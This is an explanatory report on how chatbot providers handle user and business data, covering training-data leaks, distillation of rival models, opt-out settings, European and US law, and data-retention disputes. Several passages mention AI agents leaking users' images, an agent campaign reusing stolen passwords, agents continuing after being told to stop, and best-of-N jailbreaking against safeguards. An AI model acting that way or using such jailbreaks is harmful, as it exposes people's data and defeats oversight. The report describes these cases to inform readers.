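The best-known claim comes from Amazon. In January 2023 Business Insider reported that a company lawyer had told staff not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because OpenAI might use it to train a later version. The lawyer added that some of ChatGPT's output had already closely matched existing Amazon material. People have often retold this as proof that ChatGPT had learned Amazon's secrets from Amazon employees.

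The dates make that unlikely. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the model's knowledge mostly ended in 2021, so the model could hardly have been trained on anything employees typed into it in its first weeks. The lawyer's warning was about future versions. Employees might have typed the material into an older OpenAI product, since the company could at that time train on API data by default, but nobody has produced evidence that they did.

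The matching text has more ordinary explanations. Amazon's interview questions and technical documents resemble material that is common on the public web, and some of the originals may have been there too. A capable model can also produce a short match by predicting likely wording. The lawyer gave no examples outsiders could check, so we cannot tell whether the matches were ten words long or several pages.

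In the same spring, Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT, which put it on OpenAI's computers. This was a real disclosure, but it went from a customer to the provider. Nobody has shown that a model later output the code.

Chatbots sometimes output a company's private text because they fetched it from a search index, not because the model recalled it from its weights, and users can't tell the difference from the answer. In 2025 the security firm Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could return the contents of code repositories that their owners had since made private. Copilot was getting them from copies that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had saved while the repositories were public.

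The closest confirmed case is Lee Luda, a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched in December 2020 and built from messages people had submitted to its relationship-advice app. Users soon reported that the chatbot was giving out real names and addresses. In April 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $93,000) after finding that it had trained the chatbot on users' messages without proper consent. The regulator also found that the chatbot chose its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that people had written. The private details most likely came straight from that database, so the case doesn't show that a model had memorized them.

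To confirm that a model has leaked a business's private text, someone would need the exact output, proof that the text had never been public, and provider records showing that the provider trained on the text before releasing that version of the model. The business has the first two at best, and only the provider has the records. A firm could test for leaks without those records by entering long random strings into an account that allows training, then trying to extract them from later models. It would have to wait for a new model, and one failure to extract them would prove little, since the provider might have filtered out those conversations.

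The experiments suggest that such leaks are possible but uncommon. A document that someone pastes into one conversation would probably occur only once among trillions of tokens. The risk is higher if many employees repeatedly paste the same text, such as a standard contract or a shared password, or if the provider uses the conversations for fine-tuning.

### Copying what the data taught the model

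A developer can lose much of the value of its training data even if every record stays secret, because a competitor can use distillation, training its own model (the student) on the answers of the developer's model (the teacher).

Suppose a drafting assistant reaches a point in a contract where it gives the next word as "terminate" with a probability of 70%, "end" with 20% and "cancel" with 10%. The competitor wants its student to have the same probabilities. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each word and *q* the student's, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

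−Σ *p* log *q*

added up over all the words. This total is lowest when *q* equals *p* for every word. If the API returns probabilities, the competitor can read *p* from a single response. If the API returns only text, the competitor gets one word at a time, but over many answers "terminate" will turn up about 70% of the time, and training on the answers pushes the student towards the same result. Withholding probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive without preventing it.

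Differential privacy doesn't prevent this copying either, because it protects only individual records. The developer wants its model to learn the patterns that records share, and a student model trained on the service's answers can learn them too. A developer could therefore prove that its service protects every record and still lose its commercial advantage to a competitor. The examples that developers commission from professionals are particularly exposed, because they are meant specifically to shape the answers customers receive.

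In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not allow its models to be used from China, and its terms prohibit customers from using Claude's answers to build competing models.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills sought |
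|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Using software tools, coding, data analysis |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools as an agent |

The average account sent fewer than 700 requests, which would be normal for a programmer. A limit on each account's requests low enough to stop this copying would drive away genuine customers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to the three companies by comparing internet addresses, payment and request details, and other technical evidence, sometimes with help from other firms.

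Detecting distillation can conflict with protecting customers' privacy. A provider is more likely to notice thousands of accounts asking related questions if it stores and analyses their questions. A customer with zero data retention has asked the provider to do neither once a request is complete, and the same terms would help a competitor distil the model undetected.

Three US security agencies took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, alleging "industrial-scale" distillation by six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. At talks in July 2026, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters later reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper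 ones, and distillation is not in itself illegal. The US objects to companies distilling someone else's model through false accounts and against the seller's terms.

People also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Anthropic's records are fairly good evidence that somebody sent many coordinated requests, but they can't show what happened to the answers. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without those answers, and only the Chinese developers have the data to do that.

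The number of exchanges doesn't reliably indicate their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a negligible share of a pre-training corpus, but researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with only 1,000 examples. If a Chinese model writes like Claude or even introduces itself as Claude, that is weak evidence that its developer queried Claude. The web now contains a lot of text by Claude and ChatGPT, and a developer that crawls it will collect some of that text without querying either model.

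Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic used its findings to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Chinese developers would rather have credit for their own engineering. The evidence that large-scale distillation took place is much stronger than the evidence that it explains China's progress.

American developers are also in an awkward position when they complain about copying, because they trained their models on enormous amounts of text whose authors never agreed to it. The novelist from the first section might say that a developer did to her books roughly what it now accuses a competitor of doing to its model. The comparison isn't exact, since the competitor allegedly used false accounts and broke terms it had accepted, but in both cases someone took much of the value of a body of work without asking, while the owner kept the work itself.

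### Who finds leaks and who reports them

An incident proves that data can leak in a particular way, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The number of known incidents depends heavily on how hard people have looked for them. Anthropic, Google and Meta found misbehaviour by their own agents only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted them to search, according to Seetharaman and colleagues. A company with no known incidents may have better security than OpenAI, or it may not have checked its logs.

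Outside researchers uncovered many of the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and several had gone unnoticed at the company for months. One insider estimated that staff had found roughly two dozen by mid-September, and the number was still growing. Most of the publicly known incidents concern what the agents did to other organisations' websites, so the total is not a count of training-data leaks. Oreskovic reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the slow pace of the search partly on having petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of logs to go through.

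Companies also decide how widely to investigate and how much to publish. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from looking beyond the original July incident, but OpenAI denies this. On 16 September the company published a policy of leaning towards disclosure even when an incident's significance is uncertain. Nine days later it disclosed the image leak but would not describe the images. It may have had good reasons, such as protecting the people in them, but outsiders cannot judge how serious the leak was without knowing what the images showed.

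Leaks through a model's answers are even less likely to be discovered than those in which an agent posts a file on another company's website, where someone may find it. A customer who gets a stranger's phone number from a model may assume the number is made up, and its owner never hears about it. The provider could look for such leaks by searching its stored answers for text from its private training records, but it cannot do this for customers with zero data retention, because it has not kept their answers.

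## Consent and opt-out for people who use chatbots

The images that OpenAI's agents leaked came from people who had not opted out of training. On most consumer chatbots, one setting largely decides whether a person's conversations can go into a training dataset. According to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026), most major services train on consumer conversations by default, so the setting protects only users who find and change it.

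### What the terms allow

The three best-known chatbots differ most in how long they keep conversations. The table uses OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. For Google's later changes, it uses Dellinger's *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months* (2026).

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
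| Date of terms | November and December 2026 | March 2026; retention periods from August 2025 | October 2026, with changes announced in November |
| Training on chats | On by default for Free, Plus and Pro | If the user allows it; the 2025 prompt had the switch already on | On by default for adults until November; accounts of the new default conflict |
| Where the control is | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | Privacy Settings, "Model Improvement" | Settings, History |
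| How long chats are kept | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | 18 months unless the user changes it; about two months with history off |
| Review by people | Yes, for abuse, support, legal matters and, unless the user opts out, improving models | Chats flagged for safety go to review | Yes, for a subset of chats; Google keeps those for up to three years |

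Paying for a personal subscription does not change the default. OpenAI treats its paid Plus and Pro plans like its free plan. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) reports that Google's help pages made no distinction between free and paid plans on 8 November. Business accounts have different terms, which the next section covers.

Google's November change gave users more control over training but less over storage. Until then, a Gemini user who wanted to keep future chats out of training had to turn off a setting called Keep Activity, and lost the saved history as well. Google is now letting users keep their history while refusing training. But when history is off, it will store new chats for around two months instead of 72 hours. Google says it needs them to respond to users, process feedback and protect "Google, its users, and the public". Dellinger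 asked why the period had to be so much longer, and Google declined to comment.

It isn't clear whether Gemini's new training setting is on or off by default. *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reports that both history and training are off by default. But Google's own announcement refers to "opting out" of training, which makes sense only if training is on, and the help pages from earlier in the month had it on for adults. McNeal may have misread instructions for people whose history was off. On 30 November, Google announced a similar training control for people's Search, Maps and Shopping history (Google, *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026).

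Other large services mostly follow the same pattern. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train AI models on the prompts, answers and code snippets of people with individual Copilot plans unless they opted out, but it exempted business plans. As of 2025, Microsoft's separate Copilot chatbot kept conversations for 18 months by default, and users could turn off training in its privacy settings. In July 2024 users of the social network X discovered a setting, already on, that let the company train its chatbot Grok on their posts and their conversations with it. Meta gave its American users less control. In 2025 they had no setting to stop it from training on what they typed to Meta AI, whereas Europeans could file an objection.

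### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to be the main exception. It trained on consumer conversations only if users had opted in, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms. On 28 August 2025, the company announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) that let users decide whether it could use their chats and coding sessions to improve Claude and strengthen its safeguards against abuse such as scams.

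The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, and the programming tool Claude Code when people used it through those accounts. It did not cover the plans for workplaces, governments and education, or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Whether the consumer terms apply depends on the type of account, not the content of the conversation. They apply to a lawyer who works alone and pays for Claude Pro, but not to one who asks the same question through a firm's workplace plan.

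New users chose during sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up, which they could put off by clicking "Not now". Anthropic set a deadline of 28 September and then moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude, but they could refuse training and keep their account.

The layout of Anthropic's consent window for Claude users made agreeing easier than refusing. techyes' *Anthropic user data consumers ai models training privacy*, a copy of a report in The Verge, describes a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button. The sentence about training on chats was below the button in smaller print. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants, says its switch was already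 on. Users who clicked the button without turning off the switch therefore accepted the new terms and allowed training. Someone who read only the heading and the button would have had no reason to think they had allowed training.

For users who agreed, Anthropic keeps data for five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. It says the longer period helps it develop models and improve safety. With longer storage, thieves or courts could also obtain conversations from years ago that would otherwise have been deleted.

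Anthropic limited the change to new and resumed chats, but it says the data it may use includes "the entire related conversation". Suppose the novelist from the first section asked Claude about a draft chapter in June 2025 and reopened the chat in November to ask another question. If her switch was on, Anthropic could apparently train on the chapter too. If she deleted the conversation, Anthropic would not use it in future training. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are excluded unless she copies their contents into the chat.

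Anthropic's announcement presents the change as a choice for users and calls it neither opt-in nor opt-out. Wheeler calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, and Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's notice to clients, says that Anthropic may use their data by default. Neither label fits perfectly. Under an ordinary opt-out, existing users who ignored the window would have had their chats used for training. Theirs were not used, because they eventually had to choose or stop using Claude. But users who clicked "Accept" without changing anything had allowed training, which few people would call opting in.

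### What an opt-out does not reach

Opting out of training applies only to new conversations and does not undo any training already done on earlier ones. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that after a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". Opting out also does not delete the user's chat history. If the user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the account.

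That last exception is easy to miss, but a chat stripped of names may still describe a rare illness or an unusual lawsuit in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise the person. Google has a similar exception in its October notice, under which a user's Gemini settings don't control whether it processes chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Google also keeps chats that reviewers have read when the user deletes them, although it disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers.

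Feedback is another common way that chats can be used for training despite an opt-out. If the novelist turns off training in ChatGPT, pastes in ten chapters, and clicks the thumbs-down button because one comment about the ending is silly, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, including the chapters. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's identity. Under Google's October terms, if a user with Keep Activity off sent feedback, Google could collect that user's chats from the previous 24 hours, including any uploads and data from connected apps in them.

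Companies also make exceptions for safety. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has opted out. This is a narrower use than training the next Claude, but users can't predict which conversations the systems will flag. They might flag a nurse's question about overdoses, for example. OpenAI has an exception for Trusted Access, a set of programmes for more sensitive work. During sessions in one of them, Daybreak, it may use content from a personal account to improve its models, even when the main training switch is off, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

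ChatGPT's voice mode and OpenAI's programming tool Codex have their own training controls. The Codex setting, "Include environments", governs training on additional material from the user's programming environment, and turning off the main switch does not change it. Someone who uses ChatGPT without an account has to opt out again in every browser. For a single sensitive question, a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude is more reliable, because the companies exclude these chats from model improvement even if the main switch is on. They still store the chats for a while, and OpenAI's exclusion ends if the user saves the chat.

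None of these controls helps the other people mentioned in a conversation. For example, a man may ask a chatbot how to support his sister through a divorce and include her name, diagnosis and messages. Even if she has turned off training on her own account, his setting applies to his chat. Anthropic has a separate "Non-User Privacy Policy" for people like her, and people can ask the company to delete their data or object to its use. But the sister would first have to know about the chat, and Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* warns that "these rights are limited" and that acting on requests about training data is complex.

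A chatbot setting also doesn't cover what someone has published on a website. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a signal that lets a site refuse AI training by all crawlers at once, with a few lines in the file that many sites already use to give crawlers instructions. At present, site owners have to keep adding new crawlers to a list. Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the proposal is one Anthropic employee's draft and has no formal status as an internet standard, though it could become one in practice because the four companies have promised to support it by 2027. A site can use the signal to express a preference about training only, not to set separate terms for search or for the use of a page in answering a question. The signal also doesn't cover what customers type into a chatbot, because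 the file only gives instructions to crawlers that visit the site.

### How defaults and screen design affect choices

Privacy policies are a poor way to tell people how developers use their chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the policies of six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They found that the policies often left out essential information. All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, some kept the data indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats. The study covered only what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they do.

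Few people read privacy policies or terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read. The terms of service required participants to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed that clause.

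Most people therefore decide on the basis of a screen, and several experiments have measured how much its design matters:

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utz and colleagues, 2019 | Over 80,000 visitors to a German website | Position, options and wording of cookie notices | Fewer than 0.1% would accept all cookies if every box started unticked |
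| Nouwens and colleagues, 2020 | 40 | Whether the first screen had a button to refuse | Removing it raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points |
| Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021 | 1,963 American adults | How hard the screens pushed an unwanted data-protection plan | Sign-ups rose from 11% to 26% with mild pressure and 42% with aggressive pressure |

The mild version in the last experiment is the closest to Anthropic's window. It presented accepting as the recommended choice and put refusal behind an "other options" button. It more than doubled sign-ups and, unlike the aggressive version, caused little annoyance, so a company using this design would hear few complaints.

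These results don't show what share of Claude or ChatGPT users would agree to training if nobody steered them. People clicking through a cookie notice want to read the page behind it, and they may think harder before sharing years of private conversations. Some may be glad to help improve a product they like, but hardly anyone feels that way about advertising cookies. The second experiment was also very small. Still, layout substantially changed people's answers in all the experiments, and there is no obvious reason why it wouldn't affect chatbot users too.

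There is less research on chatbots themselves. *It's a Fair Game* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 chatbot users. Mistaken ideas about how the systems worked, combined with misleading design, kept participants from understanding the risks, and humanlike conversation encouraged them to reveal more. Nineteen interviews are too few to show how common such misunderstandings are. At the time, OpenAI made people who opted out of training give up their chat history, as Google did until this November. Users may have left training on only to keep their history, so that choice was little evidence of what they thought of training.

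### Consent and objection under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. A company that trains on chats usually chooses between consent and legitimate interests.

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given by a clear action. In a 2019 case about the online lottery company Planet49, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A switch that is already on has the same defect, so someone who only clicked "Accept" on a prompt like Anthropic's would not have given valid consent. Users must also be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

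A company that relies on legitimate interests doesn't need consent, but it has to pass a three-part test. It must have a lawful and genuine interest, such as improving its product. Using the data must be necessary for that interest, which it isn't if less intrusive means would work as well. And the rights of the people concerned, considering what they would reasonably expect, must not outweigh the interest. Those people also have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company then has to stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

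According to its October notice, Google relies on legitimate interests to use chats to improve its models, but on consent to use audio and Gemini Live recordings from the same app for that purpose. A European who types a question about her marriage therefore has to object if she doesn't want Google to train on it. If she asks it aloud, Google needs her consent before it can train on the recording, even though the words and the harm from a leak could be the same.

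Most of the argument over the legitimate interests test is about necessity and balancing. In a joint opinion of December 2024, European data protection authorities accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training, depending on the facts. They suggested that companies could strengthen their position by giving people an unconditional right to opt out before training starts. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on posts from adults' public profiles, partly because users could object. The ruling was preliminary and concerned material people had already made public. A company would have a weaker case for training on private chatbot conversations, because most people would not expect anyone else to use them.

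Chats contain many details about health, religion and sexuality. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing these details unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and a legitimate interest alone isn't enough. A provider can't easily separate them from the rest of a chat, since people mention them in questions about recipes or holiday plans.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed on 19 November 2025, would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems, subject to the balancing test and to other laws that require consent. It would also add a limited exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite efforts to keep it out. People would get an unconditional right to object, so they would no longer have to give reasons based on their own situation. The European Parliament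 and the member states can still change the proposal, and it has no legal force unless they adopt it. For ordinary chats, it would mostly confirm what regulators already accept, but the exception for sensitive data would be a larger change.

### Changed terms in the United States

In the US, the main federal protection is a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The ban doesn't require opt-in consent for training. A company risks FTC action mainly when it misleads people or breaks a promise.

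In February 2024 the FTC warned, in a post titled *AI (and other) Companies: Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive*, that a company may break the law if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to its terms. The post is guidance, not a new rule, but the FTC had already brought cases over retroactive changes to privacy policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold a reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its policy. In 2023 the FTC accused the genetic testing company 1Health of expanding its data-sharing policy and applying the change to customers who had already provided DNA data.

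By this standard, Anthropic's change looks fairly safe. The company announced it publicly, showed it to every existing user and excluded dormant chats. Its treatment of resumed chats is more doubtful, since they can contain text that people wrote under the old promise. The layout of the window could also be a problem, because a screen can be deceptive even when everyone sees it. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had used misleading screens to enrol people in Prime and had made cancelling difficult. Those people lost money, however, and a user whose chat went into a training dataset would find it harder to show an injury.

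### Whether training should be on or off by default

Developers argue that training on real conversations makes models better for everyone. OpenAI says it makes them more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says it also makes the systems that detect harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group critical of the companies, agrees in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that such tools tend to become more accurate and useful with more information, but it insists that people should always be able to opt out.

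An opt-in system may collect too little data. Users get the better model whether or not they contribute, and one person's chats make almost no difference to it, so even a small worry about privacy is enough reason to refuse. If everybody reasons this way, the model improves less than most of them would like.

If people had to opt in, the main problem would probably be too few volunteers from small groups, rather than too few overall. If a service had 100 million users and 0.1% agreed, it would have 100,000 volunteers. But if one user in 10,000 spoke a particular minority language, only about ten of those volunteers would speak it. Under an opt-out system that 10% of people left, about 9,000 contributors would. Volunteers may also differ from other users, perhaps by being more interested in technology, and a model trained on their conversations could get better at helping people like them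 without improving for everyone else. A developer could fix some of this by paying people from underrepresented groups to take part.

The safety argument is weaker than it looks. Someone who uses a chatbot for fraud has a strong reason to turn training off under either system. Anthropic deals with this by using flagged conversations regardless of the setting, so it can study much of the abuse it detects without anyone else's chats. Ordinary conversations still help teach a detector what harmless requests look like, but volunteers could supply many of those. Neither company's explanation includes a figure for how much worse its models or safeguards would be without chats from everyone else.

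The case for opt-in is that leaving a default setting on is poor evidence of agreement. Many users don't know the setting exists, and those who find out later can't take back what a model has already learned. Users who never made a decision also bear the risk that someone will steal or leak the stored copies of their conversations. OpenAI already makes training opt-in for its business customers. This is probably more because businesses have lawyers and can take their money elsewhere than because OpenAI thinks their conversations deserve more privacy than a patient's conversations with a chatbot.

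A company could also make every user choose, with neither answer preselected and both buttons the same size. Anthropic came close in 2025, when it required an answer from everyone who wanted to keep using Claude, though it had preset the switch to allow training. Leaving the switch unset would have given Anthropic less training data, but it would have known that the users who agreed had meant to.

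## Promises to business and API customers

Providers do not train on the prompts and files of companies that pay for API access unless those companies agree. For most chatbot users, the default is the opposite. OpenAI adopted this policy for API customers on 1 March 2023, the day it first sold developers access to the model behind ChatGPT. According to the privacy website Stealth Cloud, it had previously trained on API data by default. The promise covers only data sent from that date on, so OpenAI may have trained on text that businesses sent earlier.

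### The standard terms

The large providers make similar promises about training but differ more in how long they keep prompts and who may read them. The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms as of late 2026, and Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's as of 2025.

| Service | Training on customers' content | Normal storage of prompts and answers | Review by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days | Possible, to check for abuse |
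| Anthropic API | Only with explicit permission | Usually 30 days | Mainly text that software has flagged |
| Google's Gemini API, paid | No | 55 days | Possible, to check for abuse |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Only with permission | Up to 30 days | Possible, for flagged text |
| Amazon Bedrock | No | None by default | None; automated checks only |

Most of these periods have exceptions. OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. In 2025, Anthropic could keep text that broke its usage rules for up to two years. Amazon's default no longer applies to Anthropic's strongest models, for reasons explained below.

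Google also offered a free version of the Gemini API under very different terms. Outside Europe, Google could use whatever developers sent through the free version to improve its products, and human reviewers could read it. A start-up that tested a prototype on the free version with real patient records would have given Google those records for training, even though it might have assumed that business terms applied because it was using an API.

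Customers normally can't download the weights of their fine-tuned models or move the models to another host. Providers often describe these models as the customer's own, but the arrangement is closer to an exclusive lease than to ownership.

### Four promises that are easy to confuse

A provider can promise not to train on a customer's data and still store it, let staff read it, and study how the customer uses the service. Suppose the law firm from earlier sections pastes a client's draft merger agreement into a hosted model. If the provider promises only not to train on the agreement, no later model will be trained on it, but a copy stays in the provider's logs for a month, where thieves could steal it or a court could order the provider to hand it over.

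Zero data retention is meant to keep the provider from holding a copy of customers' prompts. It proved useful in 2025, when the court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations. OpenAI told API customers with zero data retention that the order did not affect them because OpenAI had not stored their prompts.

But customers need OpenAI's approval to get zero data retention, and it doesn't cover every feature. If the firm fine-tunes a model on its 20,000 contracts, OpenAI keeps the uploaded files and the records of the training job until the firm deletes them, even if the firm has zero data retention for its prompts. OpenAI may also store an encrypted, processed form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. If the model uses another company's software during a task, that company's storage rules apply to the data it receives.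 OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and staff review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

A provider that promises no human review can still store text, as long as none of its employees can open it. For some customers that is enough. Lawyers, banks and drug companies often work under rules about who may see a document, and even a brief review by an outsider could break those rules. OpenAI offers Modified Abuse Monitoring to customers who want to keep their text out of its abuse logs but still need features that store data.

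Very few customers get a promise that the provider will learn nothing from their use of the service. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata, meaning data about requests rather than their text, but neither trains models on it. OpenAI says it uses metadata "to better understand how our services are used", and Anthropic says it combines and anonymises what it collects, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (2026).

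A provider can still learn a lot this way. In September 2025 Anthropic published a study of a million transcripts from its API. Software sorted the transcripts by task, and Anthropic found that businesses mostly used Claude to automate whole tasks. No customer's text appeared in the study, but Anthropic learned what its customers were paying for, which can help it decide what to build next.

Metadata can also include material that a customer might expect to count as content. OpenAI classes a "structured output schema", a template that specifies which fields the model should fill in, as system data, along with billing records and usage statistics. If the law firm's template lists the 40 points its partners check in every merger agreement, it reveals a good deal about how the firm works, even though it contains no client's secrets.

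### The dispute over 30-day retention

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, and began keeping all prompts and answers from both models for 30 days. The rule applied wherever customers bought access, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Customers with zero data retention could keep it on older models. The rule overrode agreements they had already signed when they used the new models, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

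Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. If each version has a 1% chance of succeeding, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed. Software that examines each request separately and keeps no record of it may miss an attack that is obvious when all 300 are seen together.

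In September 2026 Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites it as an example of an attack that checks on single requests can miss. Criminals also use stolen login details to get into companies' accounts, so even an honest customer's traffic may need watching.

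This is a good argument for somebody keeping the text for a while, but it doesn't show that the provider has to be the one. The rest of the dispute was largely about that point.

Anthropic predicted in its own risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026). In Forlini's *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (2026), an adviser to businesses described "an almost allergic reaction" among companies. He spoke anonymously because his employer works closely with Anthropic. The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its own staff not to use it for work, although it was selling the model to its cloud customers, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026).

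The rule's wording has changed since June. The original version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, let employees read conversations only if software had flagged them for "potential serious harm" or if the customer asked in writing. It required reviewers to use tools that prevented copying and downloading. The current version allows human review through "a controlled access path", gives flagging for "potential harm" as one example of when review can happen, and omits the sentence about copying. Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do, but customers can now hold it to fewer specific commitments.

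On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it said would let it sell its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's requirement for data logs.

Less than two weeks later, on 1 September, Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, alongside Fable 5.1. It had designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026). Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. A public beta followed in late November. Customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers, Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November in *Anthropic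 softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

The 30-day retention rule is still the default for Anthropic's strongest models, including Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Some coverage made the temporary exemption sound like a complete retreat, including the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). The exemption covers only eligible customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic can change or withdraw it, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026). The law firm might get the exemption for its own lawyers, but it would probably have to agree separate terms for the drafting assistant it offers to clients.

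### How the two systems work

Both systems change what happens to a prompt after the model processes it. Neither hides the prompt from the provider's computers, because the model has to process it in plain form to answer it.

Under Private Safety Processing, a customer with zero data retention keeps its prompts and answers in encrypted storage that it sets up and controls. OpenAI's software examines related requests together for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. It can also look for an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. If it finds something, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can show OpenAI the relevant text.

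OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Its current API terms describe a similar arrangement, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI can require for a particular customer and model after giving written notice. OpenAI's staff are not allowed to read the stored text "unless required by applicable law". This exception suggests that OpenAI may be able to decrypt the text, because staff couldn't read it even under a court order if only the customer held the keys. A customer would need to know who can decrypt the text before treating the arrangement as equivalent to zero data retention.

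OpenAI also reserves the right to what it calls Safety Retention. When it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can, with written notice, make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer. It can then keep any text its software flags and let staff read it.

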